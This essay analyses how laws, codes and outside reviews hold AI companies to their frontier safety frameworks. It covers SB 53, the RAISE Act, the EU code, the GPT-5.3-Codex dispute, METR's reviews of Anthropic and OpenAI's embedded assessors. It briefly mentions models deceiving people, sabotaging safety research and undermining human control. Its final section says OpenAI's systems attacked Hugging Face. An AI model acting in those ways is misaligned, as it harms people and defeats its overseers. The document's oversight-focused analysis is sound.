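California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors, and handles the risks of models it uses only internally. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

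California law leaves the framework's content mostly up to the company. The company must describe its thresholds, but the law lets it set them very high. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Kydland and Prescott wanted rule changes to take effect only after a long delay, but in California a change can take effect before the company explains it.

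SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. The ban applies to statements that deception law might not cover because they would mean little to a consumer.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the SaferAI study that scored twelve frameworks, notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If a missing safeguard is one violation, the maximum fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading ones. If each day without it is a separate violation, the fine could become substantial.

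New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the state can't yet enforce it. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban and brought the act close to California's law.

The EU's rules specify in more detail what a framework must contain. The AI Act imposes duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks, and a company can show compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria for risk management. They also agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. This is close to a pause commitment, and it doesn't depend on what competitors do. But each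 company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that does not sign still has to comply with the AI Act in some other way.

| Law | In force | Largest fine | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | $1 million per violation | California's attorney general |
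| RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | New York's attorney general |
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission |

The largest European fine for a company with $10 billion in revenue would be $300 million, 300 times the Californian fine for a single violation.

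### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The model was the first that OpenAI rated High for cybersecurity under its *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project argued that this rating required safeguards against misalignment, such as the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place.

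OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Its tests and its Safety Advisory Group had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on proxies. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

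Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found them unambiguous. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and the dispute was unresolved when Nolan reported it in February 2026.

Whoever is right about the wording, OpenAI chose a less demanding interpretation of its own text and published it along with the product. SB 53 didn't prevent this, but it meant that breaking a voluntary commitment could also break the law, so OpenAI had to defend its interpretation as a matter of compliance.

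OpenAI could have avoided the argument by amending the sentence before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. If the attorney general punished strained readings, companies would have more reason to revise their frameworks early, which would make the frameworks more accurate but not necessarily stricter.

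### Separate texts for regulators

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a second framework to meet their legal duties. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and kept the *Responsible Scaling Policy* as its voluntary policy. The compliance framework covers cyberattacks and nuclear and radiological weapons. Two months later, according to GovAI, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations from the voluntary policy. The compliance framework now covers these subjects more broadly than the voluntary policy does.

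OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework the EU code requires. OpenAI says its voluntary *Preparedness Framework* covers practices that may go beyond the law. Many of the thresholds in the two documents are nearly identical. For instance, the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in the *Frontier Governance Framework* matches the High threshold in the voluntary one. The documents differ more on what happens once a threshold is reached.

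| Subject | *Preparedness Framework* | *Frontier Governance Framework* |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Manipulation | Not covered | Covered, but without defined tiers |
| Standard for safeguards | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk | "Sufficiently minimize" the risk, if it exceeds acceptable levels |
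| Models at the top level | Halt development until safeguards are specified | No release while the risk is unacceptable, but no explicit duty to halt development |
| Rival releases a dangerous model | OpenAI may lower its requirements, under conditions | No such clause |

The legal text is more exact about procedure. OpenAI will assess the framework at least once every 12 months, publish and justify material changes within 30 days, and decide every six months whether to update its reports on its most capable models. If it finds it hasn't adhered to the EU code, it will write and carry out a plan to fix the problem.

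The legal text is no more exact than the voluntary one on the most important decisions, and is sometimes less exact. OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", and it "may" consult outside experts. Its voluntary threshold for AI that speeds up AI research specifies a fivefold acceleration, but the closest tiers in the legal text compare a model with expert humans and give no rate of progress.

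The strictest promise, an explicit duty to halt development, is also missing from the framework OpenAI has designated for SB 53. When OpenAI paused work on Astra in August 2026, that duty came from the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, which OpenAI is now rewriting. If OpenAI removed the duty, it might not even have to publish a justification under SB 53, since the designated framework would stay the same. A court could take a different view, because OpenAI describes its practices in the two frameworks together and refers readers of the designated one to the *Preparedness Framework* for details of how it approves releases. The ban on misleading statements could also still apply to the voluntary framework.

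A company can make a reasonable case for keeping its voluntary policy separate from its legal text. If the two were combined, the threat of fines could lead lawyers to remove ambitious promises, as with privacy policies. But keeping those promises in the voluntary policy means that the ones most likely to stop a model remain the easiest to change.

### Reviews of compliance

In 2025, Aidan Homewood and colleagues, several of them at GovAI, proposed that an independent party regularly assess whether each AI company is following its own framework. They expected reviews to improve compliance and to reassure outsiders, who otherwise have little way to check it. They acknowledged that reviews cost money, could embarrass a company, and could expose its secrets. Their proposal describes minimalist, more ambitious, and comprehensive versions of each part of a review, including who conducts it, what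 reviewers may see, and how much they publish.

Anthropic's policy already requires a limited outside review, in which a third party checks once a year whether the company has met its main procedural commitments. The reviewer could establish that a risk report was late, but wouldn't be asked whether the safeguards described in it were good enough. Outside certifiers in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program had a similar limitation. Even internal checks are uncommon in written frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks and gave seven of them zero for involving internal auditors.

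A compliance review works best when the rules are exact. If they are vague, the reviewer has to decide what they mean, much as a judge would. Companies have so far been more willing to let outsiders assess their evidence than to accept an outsider's interpretation of their rules.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic's risk reports is the best example of what a well-informed reviewer can change. In its review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey about how people used the model, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its own conclusion partly on tests it had run separately. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and published one review of the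 original version and another that anticipated the changes.

The August report led to a more serious disagreement. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares what Anthropic told the public with what it told METR. Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

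The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. But Anthropic's threshold for AI research depends on a doubling of the pace of progress, so describing the figure as below two suggested that the company had not yet reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called the company's "early warning threshold".

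METR's separate assessment that day estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the plausible range was about 1.3 to 3 times. Readers can't check most of the basis for this estimate because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

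That is a plausible reason, since details of how a company speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals. The redactions also mean the public has to trust METR's judgment in place of Anthropic's. METR made this easier by listing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine them.

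Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met based on expected progress, not METR's finding. Still, a company that has said its acceleration is less than twofold will find that claim harder to defend once an outsider has seen the private figures and publicly disagreed. METR could do this because it had access to the figures and an exact threshold to compare them with.

The terms of review also matter. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of an earlier, lighter review of another section of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed this veto power and reported that Anthropic had redacted nothing. By November, METR was working under different terms, under which Anthropic could redact any non-public information but METR could tell readers whether its findings depended on the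 redacted information.

None of these reviews seems to have happened because Anthropic's policy required it. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report, but Zvi noted that it hadn't. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably stop inviting it.

### Assessors inside the companies

Embedded assessors are outside researchers who work within an AI company, with access to some of its internal systems. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had committed to them "voluntarily and unilaterally", and METR is among the organizations that now have this access at Anthropic. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

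OpenAI delivered something narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine human control.

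OpenAI controls most of the terms. It approves the Transluce staff who take part and decides on requests for more access. It can ask Transluce to redact non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those results could be the most important, since a company may use its most capable model for months before releasing it. Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews with employees matter because "they help you find your blind spots."

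Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose its partners well, but concludes that the program doesn't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak with other employees.

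Some of the terms do give the assessors influence. They can tell the public when OpenAI has refused a request and how the refusal affected their conclusions. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to redact a finding just because it is unfavorable. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI and will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. METR will choose its own priorities within its study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire's work is less like an audit, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

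The program also falls short of what GovAI had recommended two months earlier in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which called for continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate problems. The pilots are temporary, though OpenAI does have a way to escalate problems, at least for Transluce. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants assessors to give companies time to fix problems before publishing. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but would make less sense for a finding that the company had misread its own framework.

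### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for the companies to maintain internal controls, monitor their own systems, get independent audits and have their boards oversee frontier models. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reported that the accord contains four layers of controls and leaves room for federal legislation later. The headline indicates that the accord was presented as "morally binding", but *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) confirmed that it creates no legally binding rules. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves".

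The accord could still bind companies in the broader sense of making them do something expensive. OpenAI says its embedded assessors fulfill its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds that plausible. But Altman had already promised more on September 12, seventeen days before the signing. The accord may have made it easier for OpenAI to deliver less, because the company could cite a joint promise it had kept without mentioning Altman's stricter one, which it hadn't kept.

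### Effects on reinterpretation and revision

The table gives a judgment of how each arrangement changes the two easiest ways out of a commitment.

| Arrangement | Cost of reinterpretation | Cost of revision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Higher, if the attorney general is willing to challenge a company's reading | Slightly higher, because the company must publish a reason |
| RAISE Act | Probably similar to SB 53 once in force | Probably similar |
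| EU code | Higher, because the AI Office can examine the framework | Higher, because the new text must still meet the code |
| Separate legal framework | Possibly lower for the voluntary text | Possibly lower for the voluntary text |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | Higher for procedural duties only | Unchanged |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic | Higher | Mostly unchanged |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Slightly higher | Unchanged |
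| White House Accord | Little changed | Little changed |

Most of these arrangements constrain how a company reinterprets its framework. A regulator or reviewer can dispute what the company claims about its models, but only the EU code limits how far the company can later weaken the framework itself. Even that limit depends on how the AI Office treats a company that redefines "acceptable" risk, and on whether the company would rather pay a fine of 3% of its revenue than hold back a model.

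Another weakness of the outside reviews is that the companies can revise them too. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to embedded assessors within a few weeks in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face and while the public was paying close attention. No law described here requires the companies to keep the assessors or to give them the same access next year.
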